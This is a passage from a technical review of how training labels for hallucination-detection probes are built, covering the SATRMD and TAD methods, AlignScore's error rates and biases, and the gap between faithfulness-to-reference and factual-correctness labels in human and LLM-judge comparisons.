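Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the good tokens' hidden states and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in a hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a hidden state had only two independent numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A token that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first number has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in only the second, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, because good tokens rarely differ that much from the mean in the second number.

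A token can also be far from the mean just because it is rare in any kind of text. The method therefore fits a second mean and covariance to tokens the model generates for a background dataset, and subtracts the token's distance from this background distribution. If a token's distance is 30 from the good answers and 28 from the background, its relative distance is 2.

1. The language model answers the training questions, and a quality metric scores each answer against its reference. The metric is exact match (whether the answer is identical to the reference) or AlignScore, depending on the dataset.
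2. The researcher splits the scored answers into two parts.
3. From the first part, the researcher keeps only the good answers. For five datasets, including TriviaQA and the mathematics dataset GSM8k, these are the exact matches. For the others, which consist of summaries and longer answers, they are the answers with an AlignScore above 0.3.
4. All tokens of the remaining answers go into one pool, and the researcher computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each layer.
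5. For each answer in the second part, the researcher computes the relative distance of every token at every layer and averages over the tokens. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 32 numbers per answer.
6. Neighbouring layers give similar distances, and a linear model overfits easily when its inputs are strongly correlated. Principal component analysis therefore compresses the numbers into 10 combinations that preserve as much of their variation as possible.
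7. A linear regression learns to predict the negative quality score from these 10 numbers. An answer with an AlignScore of 0.85 has the target −0.85, and one with 0.10 has −0.10, so a higher prediction means a worse answer.
8. Finally, the researcher recomputes the means and covariance matrices from the good answers in both parts.

Step 2 splits the answers so that the regression is trained on distances like those of new answers. If the same answers were used to compute the mean and to train the regression, the good ones would lie closer to the mean than new good answers do, because they helped to set it. Some versions of the method add the probability of the whole answer as another input to the regression, or combine the two scores afterwards.

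On the datasets without exact match, AlignScore errors can enter at steps 3 and 7. In step 3, they can put tokens from bad answers into the good pool or keep tokens from good answers out. In step 7, they can shift the target directly. An answer that scores 0.35 counts as good in step 3, so all of its tokens enter the pool, including those in any sentence that the reference contradicts, but as a regression target in step 7, 0.35 is closer to the value for a worthless answer than for a perfect one.

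Vazhentsev and colleagues varied the cut-off in step 3 and found that it usually made little difference, except on MedQUAD, a dataset of medical questions, where 0.3 did clearly better than the alternatives. They explain that a cut-off of 0.1 lets in incorrect answers and one of 0.8 excludes some correct ones. This test covers only token selection, because the regression target has no cut-off.

### TAD: a target for every token

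SATRMD reads every token but has one regression target for the whole answer. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (August 2024), also by a team led by Vazhentsev, introduced TAD (trainable attention-based dependency), which has a target for each token. TAD addresses a weakness in the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words. Each probability is conditional on the preceding words, so after an early mistake the model can be very confident about the rest. In the paper's example, Gemma 7b has to name the language with the most speakers that isn't an official language of the United States. It starts with "Spanish", to which it gives a low probability, and then gives high probabilities to all the tokens that follow.

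TAD corrects each probability using the confidence in the previous token:

$$p_i = c_i\, p_{i-1} + G_i\,(1 - p_{i-1})$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ is correct, and $c_i$ is the probability the language model assigned to that token. $G_i$ is the probability that token $i$ is correct even though the previous token was wrong. The previous step gives $p_{i-1}$, but $G_i$ is unknown, so TAD trains a regression model to predict $G_i$ from $c_i$, $p_{i-1}$ and the attention weights between the two tokens.

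To get training values for $G_i$, the team needs values for $p_i$, and no dataset says which tokens are correct. They try two substitutes. One checks only whether the token appears anywhere in the reference $y$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the token is in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The other combines this check with $s$, the AlignScore between the whole answer and the reference:

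$$\hat{p}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1 + s}{2} & \text{if the token is in } y \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The results for a high and a low AlignScore are:

| Substitute | Token in reference | Token not in reference |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap and an AlignScore of 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Overlap and an AlignScore of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Overlap alone gives a correct synonym 0, and it gives the word "the" in a completely wrong answer 1 if the word also appears in the reference. Adding AlignScore reduces both errors. The synonym gets 0.8 in an answer with an AlignScore of 0.8, and "the" gets 0.55 in an answer with an AlignScore of 0.1.

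The combined formula gives tokens that appear in the reference a target $(1 - s)/2$ higher than tokens that don't. This gap is largest in bad answers and too small to locate a mistake in an answer that AlignScore rates highly, even though each token gets its own target. For example, if the answer is "The capital of France is London", the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and the AlignScore is 0.1, then "London" gets 0.1 and the other words get 0.55, which correctly locates the error. But if a long answer scores 0.8 and contains a false sentence, the words of that sentence get at least 0.8, hardly less than the 0.9 of a correct word that also appears in the reference.

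The remaining step is to solve the earlier formula for $G_i$:

$$G_i = \frac{\hat{p}_i - c_i\, \hat{p}_{i-1}}{1 - \hat{p}_{i-1}}$$

Suppose an answer has an AlignScore of 0.8, the previous token is not in the reference, the current token is, and the language model gave the current token a probability of 0.9. The target is (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. Now suppose another answer has an AlignScore of 0.1, the previous token is in the reference, the current token is not, and the probability is still 0.9. The target is (0.1 − 0.9 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about −0.88.

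A probability can't be negative, so the label no longer has the meaning the derivation gave it, though a linear regression can still train on it. With overlap alone, $\hat{p}_{i-1}$ is 1 whenever the previous token is in the reference, which makes the denominator 0. An implementation has to cap $\hat{p}_{i-1}$ just below 1 or handle such tokens some other way.

Once trained, TAD processes a new answer from left to right, predicting each $G_i$ and computing each $p_i$. It then combines the probabilities into one score by averaging them or summing their logarithms. The effect of this choice varies by task, as does the effect of the choice between the two substitutes.

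The version without AlignScore in its formula still depends on AlignScore, because the team used it to choose the settings of the regression models. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating. They kept the settings with the best average PRR, using AlignScore as the quality score. Comparing the two versions therefore shows the effect of adding AlignScore to the target, but not how a probe would perform if AlignScore were not used anywhere in its development.

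The targets also depend on which text AlignScore treats as the claim. TAD's formula leaves this open, giving AlignScore only as a similarity "between" the two texts. Both SATRMD's and TAD's experiments ran in LM-Polygraph. If they used the library's default, the reference was the claim, and false additions in the model's output did not lower the targets.

In the version of *Unconditional Truthfulness* published in November 2025, the regression model predicts the quality score of the generated text instead of $G_i$. This removes the negative targets and the division by zero, but the labels still depend on the quality metric. The model's inputs include its own uncertainty scores for earlier tokens, which don't exist until a model has been trained. Training therefore has two stages, and an intermediate model from the first stage supplies those scores for the second.

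### Labels from other automatic signals

Some researchers combine several easily obtained signals instead of using one metric. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama 2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. The probe dataset has 10,500 examples for training and development and 5,000 for testing, each with two labels.

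They call one of these the hybrid label, and it comes from simple rules:

- If the answer contains one of the dataset's reference answers word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation, it counts as good.
- Otherwise, MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors, measures the similarity between the answer and each reference. The answer counts as good if the highest similarity is at least 0.72.
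- For unanswerable questions, the answer counts as good if it contains a phrase such as "not enough information", and as hallucinated if it makes a specific factual claim.

Salehmohamed and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.72 to balance precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged) on a validation set. Calculating either measure requires correct labels, but the researchers describe their framework as free of human annotation, so it is unclear how they arrived at this number.

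The other label comes from an LLM judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reads the passage, question and answer and decides whether the passage fully supports the answer. The probes learn from this label. Salehmohamed and colleagues store the hybrid label alongside it but leave a weighted mixture of the two for future work. To allow for errors in the judge's verdicts, they train with label smoothing, which replaces 1 with 0.975 and 0 with 0.025 to discourage extremely confident predictions. This treats every verdict as equally doubtful, even where the two labels disagree.

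The two labels assign the roles of context and claim in opposite ways. The word-for-word rule treats the reference as the claim and checks whether the answer contains it, as LM-Polygraph's default does, so an answer that adds something false to the reference still passes. So does "It was not 1903" if the reference is "1903". The judge treats the answer as the claim and the passage as the context, so an unsupported addition should fail. Salehmohamed and colleagues report that the labels disagree disproportionately often on answers that are close to a reference but go beyond what the passage supports. We would expect this from the definitions even if neither labeller made a mistake. A probe trained on the hybrid label would learn a different property from one trained on the judge's verdicts, although both would be called hallucination detectors.

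Labels can also come from the language model itself, without any reference. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes a 2022 method, P(IK), which counts a question as known if the model's repeatedly sampled answers are correct, so it still needs a way to check the answers. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) removes that need. It has the model assess a statement once, estimates the model's uncertainty from the reasoning, and uses the result as a "pseudolabel" for training a probe on the internal states. This removes errors caused by short or incomplete references, but if the model is confident that a false statement is true, the statement is labeled true in the training data.

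## How accurate is AlignScore, and what does it get wrong?

AlignScore ranks supported claims above unsupported ones fairly well on older summarisation benchmarks when it is given the right source as context. It does worse on text from large language models, which is what probes need labels for, and it loses more accuracy when a researcher converts its scores into yes/no labels.

### Ranking claims on four benchmarks

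The widest comparison is in Wang and colleagues' April 2024 paper on LIM-RA (Less Is More – Robust AlignScore), their retrained version of the metric. They ran AlignScore on 33 datasets from four benchmarks. Each example has a context, a claim and a yes/no label for whether the context supports the claim.

| Benchmark | Contents | Examples | AlignScore's average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Five datasets of summaries, mostly of news | 4,578 | 0.829 |
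| TRUE | 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification | 105,121 | 0.862 |
| SummEdits | Ten datasets of summaries into which GPT-3.5 Turbo inserted errors, on subjects from legal bills to Shakespeare | 6,348 | 0.806 |
| LLMR | Seven datasets, mostly of text by ChatGPT, including news summaries, biographies and statements about research papers | 25,340 | 0.685 |

The TRUE result somewhat overstates AlignScore's accuracy because three of the TRUE datasets resemble AlignScore's training data. The AUROC is between 0.949 and 0.984 on those three, and the average without them is 0.820.

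The result on LLMR (large language model response), a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, matters most for probes because its claims are closest to the outputs that a probe learns from. AlignScore's AUROC there is 0.685, which means it ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one only about two times out of three. Automated procedures produced the errors in LLMR and people checked the results, so errors that a model makes unprompted could be easier or harder to detect. The average across the seven datasets is rough because four of them have only 200 examples each, few enough for chance to move an AUROC by several points. Each of the four still counts as much as HaluEval, a set of 20,000 news summaries on which AlignScore reached 0.731.

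In all four benchmarks, the context is a source text and the claim is the text to be checked. LM-Polygraph's default setting reverses these roles, so the benchmark figures don't directly apply to the labels it produces. Using a short reference instead of a full source also adds errors.

### Names and numbers

Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore can give a high score to a claim with a wrong name and a low score to one with a correct number. One context mentions that Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 when Napoleon married her. A claim that repeats this scores 0.991, and it still scored 0.965 when they changed her name to "Mari Louze". Another context gives the elevation of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 feet. A claim with "2,000 ft" scores 0.981, but removing the comma to make it "2000 ft" lowers the score to 0.021.

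As labels, the first would be a false negative and the second a false positive. Often only a letter or two distinguishes one person's name from another's, as with Smith and Smyth, so "Mari Louze" may be more than a typing error. The comma is more worrying for anyone labelling model outputs, because a language model and a reference may well format numbers differently.

To see how common such errors are, Wang and colleagues built two larger tests from claims supported by their contexts. For the name test, Mistral-7B, a small open language model, changed a letter or two in the name of a person or organisation. For the number test, it either rephrased a number ("100" to "one hundred"), which leaves the claim supported, or changed it ("100" to "101"). AlignScore's AUROC was 0.643 on names and 0.864 on numbers. So it handles most numbers correctly, and the missing comma is an extreme case, but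 it detects slightly altered names poorly.

### Noise in the training data

Some of AlignScore's errors may come from its training data. Wang and colleagues found that many of the answers T5 generated as incorrect options for question-answering datasets were similar or identical to the correct ones. Such examples teach the encoder to give supported claims low scores. The step that combined each question and answer into a statement also often produced poor-quality statements.

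Wang and colleagues cleaned the data by removing made-up answers that were too similar to the correct ones, joining each question and answer without rewriting them, and dropping four datasets that didn't improve results. They also excluded contexts of 512 tokens or more, since the encoder might cut off the sentence that supported the claim. They then took 20,000 examples per dataset from the remaining data, for a total of 452,000, about a tenth of AlignScore's 4.7 million.

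| Model | Training data | Average AUROC on SummaC, TRUE and SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (RoBERTa) | 4.7 million examples | 0.832 |
| RoBERTa | Cleaned tenth | 0.841 |
| DeBERTa, already trained on NLI | None of AlignScore's data | 0.821 |
| DeBERTa, already trained on NLI | Cleaned tenth | 0.860 |
| LIM-RA | Same, plus altered names and numbers | 0.864 |

With the same type of encoder, training on a tenth of the data worked slightly better than training on all of it. This is good evidence that much of the original data was useless or harmful, but the gain was only about 0.01. Switching to DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and starting from a version already trained on NLI produced a gain about twice as large. Less data was not always better, since RoBERTa did best with 1.6 million cleaned examples and DeBERTa with 452,000.

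Cleaning the training data did not improve performance on the name test. The DeBERTa model trained only on the cleaned data had an AUROC of 0.640, practically the same as AlignScore's. When Wang and colleagues added about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers, the AUROC rose to 0.848. The training data had apparently lacked examples in which a small change to a name mattered. On LLMR, even LIM-RA reached only 0.732, so neither noisy data nor missing examples explain most of AlignScore's difficulty with text from language models.

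### From a ranking to labels

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good labels, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose all supported claims in a dataset score between 0.92 and 0.99, and all unsupported ones between 0.60 and 0.90. The AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels every claim as supported. Wang and colleagues also report AlignScore's balanced accuracy, which was 74.0% on SummaC and 71.9% on SummEdits. Random guessing would get 50%.

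LLM-AggreFact is a better guide to the errors that language models make on their own, because nobody inserted errors into its claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which combines ten existing human-labelled datasets. It covers summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from language models and search engines, and sentences from Wikipedia. AlignScore's balanced accuracy on it was 70.4% with a cut-off of 0.5.

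This average hides large differences in the type of error. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) measured the two error rates separately on a later version of the benchmark, split into 14 datasets. The table shows AlignScore's results on seven of them, again with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Dataset | Claims | Unsupported claims labelled "good" (false negatives) | Supported claims labelled "hallucinated" (false positives) |
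|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 93.2% | 1.5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 55.9% | 12.7% |
| LFQA | Long answers | 24.2% | 12.3% |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning | 16.2% | 10.1% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Individual facts from ChatGPT | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 32.9% | 53.5% |
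| Average of all 14 | | 37.3% | 21.6% |

Two probes trained on AlignScore labels could therefore learn opposite errors. AlignScore would label nearly all hallucinations as supported in news summaries like those in AggreFact-CNN, but would label half of the supported claims as hallucinated in data like WiCE. A researcher with a new dataset can't tell in advance which error will be more common.

How often a label is right also depends on the share of sentences that are hallucinated. If a model writes 1,000 sentences and 200 are unsupported, AlignScore, at the average error rates in the table, would label about 125 of those 200 "hallucinated", along with about 173 of the 800 supported sentences. Only 42% of the 298 sentences labelled "hallucinated" would then be unsupported, as would 11% of the 702 labelled "good".

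Averaging over sentences probably explains part of the extreme result on AggreFact-CNN. It is the only dataset in the table where each claim is a whole summary, about three sentences long, and averaging can let a summary pass even if one sentence is unsupported. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues broke claims down into individual facts and counted a claim as supported only if AlignScore found every fact supported. AlignScore's balanced accuracy on AggreFact-CNN rose from 52.4% to 65.6%, though its average over all datasets rose by only 1.1 points. The dataset is also difficult for other reasons, since GPT-4 Turbo, which doesn't average over sentences, missed 71.2% of the unsupported summaries.

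Choosing a better cut-off helps only a little on average. When Tang and colleagues used human-labelled examples to pick the best cut-off for each dataset, AlignScore's average rose from 70.4% to 72.2%. Its result on AggreFact-CNN improved by ten points, but on two other datasets the tuned cut-off did slightly worse than 0.5 on the test data. They note that most checkers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes in the cut-off have little effect.

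The best cut-off also depends on what it is used for. Godbole and Jia tuned the cut-off of a newer checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on one language model's answers, then used the checker to estimate how often five other models hallucinated. On one set of answers, the estimates were off by an average of 14.4 percentage points before tuning. Choosing the cut-off to get the total number of hallucinations right reduced this error to 3.4 points, but choosing it for the highest balanced accuracy increased the error to 20.2 points.

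### Newer checkers

AlignScore was the most accurate of the earlier specialised checkers that Tang and colleagues tested, but newer checkers are more accurate. Tang and colleagues trained their own MiniCheck models on synthetic examples written with GPT-4. One of them, MiniCheck-RBTA, is AlignScore's encoder with further training on 14,000 of these examples, less than 0.3% of the number in AlignScore's original training data. Bespoke Labs later developed Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has seven billion parameters, about twenty times as many as AlignScore. Godbole and Jia compared these models on the same 14 datasets.

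| Checker | Balanced accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 76.9% | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.7% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 73.3% | 24.4% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | 72.2% | 34.7% | 21.0% |
| AlignScore | 70.5% | 37.3% | 21.6% |

After the extra training, AlignScore's encoder misses far fewer unsupported claims but flags more supported ones, so the gain in balanced accuracy is small. More accurate labellers can also differ on which outputs are hallucinated. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B are almost equally accurate, yet on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either were flagged by both. Probes trained on each model's labels would therefore learn from substantially different sets of positives.

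LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, an undated post by the benchmark's creators, ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Wizwand's *Fact-checking on AggreFact Xsum*, a page that collects published scores, lists February 2025 results of 76.4% for GPT-4o, 74.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 68.0% for AlignScore on one of the news datasets. All of these judges are now old, and better ones may have widened the gap with AlignScore.

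A more recent but narrow test gave encouraging results. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so he could recognise every false statement. The best LLM judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. This score is hard to compare with results on LLM-AggreFact, because all the questions concern one person and a complete, reliable biography is rarely available.

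Part of the remaining error may lie in the human labels, since even careful people disagree on some examples. When three people independently checked 80 of the synthetic MiniCheck examples, each person's verdicts matched the group's final verdicts only 85% to 88% of the time on average, often because it was unclear how much a reader may reasonably infer.

AlignScore's remaining advantage over GPT-4 is its price, but the smaller MiniCheck models are about as cheap. Tang and colleagues estimated that checking the benchmark's 13,000 test examples cost $0.20 with AlignScore, $0.20 to $0.24 with the smaller MiniCheck models, and $107 with GPT-4.

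### Reliance on surface features

A checker can do well on a benchmark without comparing meanings if simple cues, such as the number of shared words, predict the human labels. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether six metrics, including AlignScore, rely on such cues. They trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features alone. They counted a summary as easy if the network classified it correctly and confidently, and as hard if the network was confidently wrong. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and considerably worse on the hard ones. This is consistent with a reliance on surface cues but doesn't prove it, because the hard group would also include summaries with subtle errors and summaries that the human annotators mislabeled.

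Ramprasad and Wallace next tested the metrics more directly, using inconsistent summaries that people had minimally corrected and GPT-4 rewrites meant to change the wording but not the facts. A good metric's score should change with the corrections but not with the rewording. AlignScore's changed with both. Its score also rose when they left the error in place and added a random sentence from the source. For most metrics, this addition raised the score about as much as a real correction did, or more.

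AlignScore averages its sentence scores, and that alone can let a text containing a false sentence pass. If a false sentence scores 0.2 and a copied one scores 0.95, their average is 0.575, which passes a cut-off of 0.5. A language model that repeats parts of its source around a false statement raises its score this way, even without any attempt to game the metric.

Phrases that add no content can also raise the score. Ramprasad and Wallace searched high-scoring summaries for typical word pairs and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. Adding such a phrase to a summary raised its scores from AlignScore and similar metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. In one example, which they chose for its large effect, the claim "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013" scored 0.33 alone and 0.76 with an added sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.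 Averaging can't explain this increase, because a score of 0.33 for the first sentence and a perfect 1 for the second would average only 0.665. The added words must have changed how the encoder scored the original claim, perhaps because it processed both sentences as one. Language models sometimes begin summaries with "The document discusses", so this stylistic habit could affect the labels.

The LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, was much harder to mislead in this way, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. It rated the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate.

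Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appear in the source, and found a related bias. Checkers tended to miss unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, and to flag supported claims that paraphrased heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. The analysis didn't include AlignScore, but it included MiniCheck-RBTA, which uses the same encoder. A probe trained on labels with this bias could learn to treat paraphrasing as a sign of hallucination.

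### Long documents, inference and other languages

Splitting a long context into chunks can hide support that is spread over two of them, but it can also produce chance matches. Godbole and Jia measured the net effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and on chunks of 500 tokens. On average, chunking raised its false positive rate from 16.0% to 20.5% and lowered its false negative rate from 30.6% to 27.7%. On WiCE, the false positive rate rose from 15.7% to 35.7%. Lost support was therefore the bigger problem, and it probably contributes to AlignScore's 51.3% false positive rate on WiCE, since AlignScore's chunks are even shorter.

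However, length alone has no consistent effect. LLMR includes two tests on research papers, each with versions for papers of up to 4,000 and up to 16,000 tokens. On the longer version, AlignScore's AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.594 in one test and rose from 0.718 to 0.752 in the other.

Checking some claims also requires inference across several sentences. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview in which airlines blame both weather and labour disputes for their problems. An expert replies that he understands about the weather but that labour is within the airlines' control. A summary saying that experts reject both excuses is wrong, but to notice the error, a checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks and consider each excuse separately.

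One test of this ability used documents GPT-4 wrote, in which two sentences support a fact only in combination, and versions with one of the two missing. A second test used real documents with individual sentences removed. On each test, AlignScore did better than the other established checkers but worse than models trained on only 7,000 synthetic examples of the other test's type. The comparison favours those models somewhat, because both types of example were made in similar ways. Still, training AlignScore's encoder on the two types together raised its balanced accuracy on the human-labelled benchmark from 70.4% to 72.7%, so at least part of the weakness is real.

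Scoring each sentence without its neighbours mattered less. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense alone, for example by replacing pronouns with names. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven of the datasets, but AlignScore's average stayed at 70.4%.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that the metrics they tested were mainly designed for English, and Tang and colleagues could find no human-labelled dataset of language-model outputs in other languages to test their own metric on. Anyone who uses AlignScore to label outputs in another language, such as German or Hindi, would first have to measure its error rates in that language.

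## Does consistency with a reference mean that an answer is true?

It does if the reference is true, because whatever follows from a true text is also true. But an answer can also be true without following from the reference. A reference of two or three words leaves out nearly everything a language model might correctly add, and even a perfect scorer would label such additions unsupported. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, measures how much this matters by comparing automatic labels with 900 human ones.

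### Two definitions of a hallucination

Valjakka and colleagues treat an answer $a$ as a set of individual claims $c$, and write $R$ for the reference answers that the dataset gives for the question. $R \models c$ means that the reference supports the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. $R \not\models c$ means only that support is missing, perhaps because the reference doesn't cover the matter at all. Let $F$ be the set of claims that are specific enough to check and turn out to be false. The two definitions, in which 1 stands for "hallucinated", can then be written as

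$$y_{\text{faith}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \not\models c \text{ for some } c \in a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \models \neg c \text{ or } c \in F \text{ for some } c \in a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it makes a claim that the reference doesn't support. It fails the factual-correctness criterion if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts, or if it gets a specific, checkable detail (a name, date, number or place) wrong. Zha and colleagues' definition of consistency for AlignScore matches the faithfulness criterion, since it requires the context to contain all the information in the claim.

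Take the question "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" with the reference "Leonardo da Vinci". There are four cases.

| Answer | Case | Faithfulness label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo da Vinci painted it. | Correct answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leonardo da Vinci painted it, and it hangs in the National Gallery in London. | Correct answer, false addition | 1 | 1 |
| Michelangelo painted it. | Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
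| Leonardo da Vinci painted it, and it hangs in the Louvre in Paris. | Correct answer, true addition | 1 | 0 |

Only the answer about the Louvre gets different labels from the two criteria. Under the formulas, a remark too vague to check, such as "It is a much-loved picture", would also get different labels, because the reference doesn't support it but it isn't a verifiable falsehood.

If everything in the reference is true, it can't support a false claim, so every answer that fails the correctness criterion also fails the faithfulness criterion. A perfect faithfulness labeller would therefore produce false positives but no false negatives when measured against factual correctness. If the reference is false, both criteria can flag a true answer. They would both flag "Leonardo da Vinci" if the dataset wrongly named Raphael as the painter, since $y_{\text{fact}}$ counts any contradiction of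 the reference as a hallucination.

### The human labels

To see how large the effect is, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300 questions. One annotator checked the 900 answers for factual correctness, first against the reference and then, if the reference didn't settle a claim, against Wikipedia or a web search. The annotator labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as good. The hallucination rate was 72% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each of the other two datasets.

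A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who flipped coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here $p_e$ was about 0.50, so kappa was about (0.903 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.81. That is strong agreement, and it gives an idea of how well an automatic labeller could hope to do.

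### Entailment and word overlap err in opposite directions

The automatic labeller closest to AlignScore in this study was T5-11B, a language model trained on NLI data. It took the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and labelled an answer "hallucinated" if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. It flagged 288 of the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, while the annotator found only 134 hallucinations. The two agreed on 48% of the answers. Labelling at random at the same two rates would give 45% agreement, so kappa was (0.48 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.05.

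The next table adds up the errors over all three models. The kappas are averages.

| Labeller | Kappa | False positives (of 499 good answers) | False negatives (of 401 hallucinated answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, cut-off 0.5 | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best cut-off | 0.33 | 187 | 120 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |

With the standard cut-off, over 98% of the entailment model's errors were false positives, as expected from the definitions. When Valjakka and colleagues used the human labels to choose the best cut-off, it fell to 0.01 for all three models, but agreement remained modest. The entailment model gave 187 good answers a probability below 1% and 120 hallucinated ones a higher probability, so no cut-off could fully separate the two groups.

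True additions may not explain all of these false positives. A reference as short as "Melbourne" can hardly support a full sentence, so the model could also reject a correct answer that adds nothing. Short answers can cause errors too. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of low-compute hallucination detectors, found that entailment models wrongly flagged correct answers such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II" because they contain too little to confirm.

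ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, mostly made the opposite error. Its best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that several detector studies use. Suppose the reference is "Jimmy Carter" and a correct 50-word answer contains that name once. The answer includes all of the reference's words, but they make up only 4% of it, so the usual combined score (F1) is about 0.08. A cut-off low enough to accept this answer also accepts wrong answers that share a few words with the reference. BERTScore, which compares word vectors instead of words, did not err consistently in either direction.

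### Changing a judge's criterion

An LLM judge can apply either definition, depending on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges a faithfulness prompt, which defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and told them not to use outside knowledge. They then gave the same judges a correctness prompt, in which only contradictions and false specific details count as hallucinations, and a claim doesn't count just because the reference doesn't mention it.

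| Judge | Prompt | Average kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 0.29 | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 0.33 | 26 | 260 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model. GPT-5.4 changed most. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 good answers. Its kappa on Mistral-7B's answers was 0.02 with that prompt and 0.62 with the correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed because it had already accepted most true additions under the faithfulness prompt. It may have applied the instruction less literally than GPT-5.4, but the study doesn't identify the cause. Llama-3-8B was the judge in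 both combinations that got worse. The correctness prompt made it far too lenient, although it had passed a simple test of all the rules in the prompt.

The two prompts also differed in structure, since the correctness prompt included a list of rules and a decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

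| Criterion | Short prompt (kappa) | Structured prompt (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the criterion. The short correctness prompt contained only a brief definition and one sentence saying that true information absent from the reference is not a hallucination.

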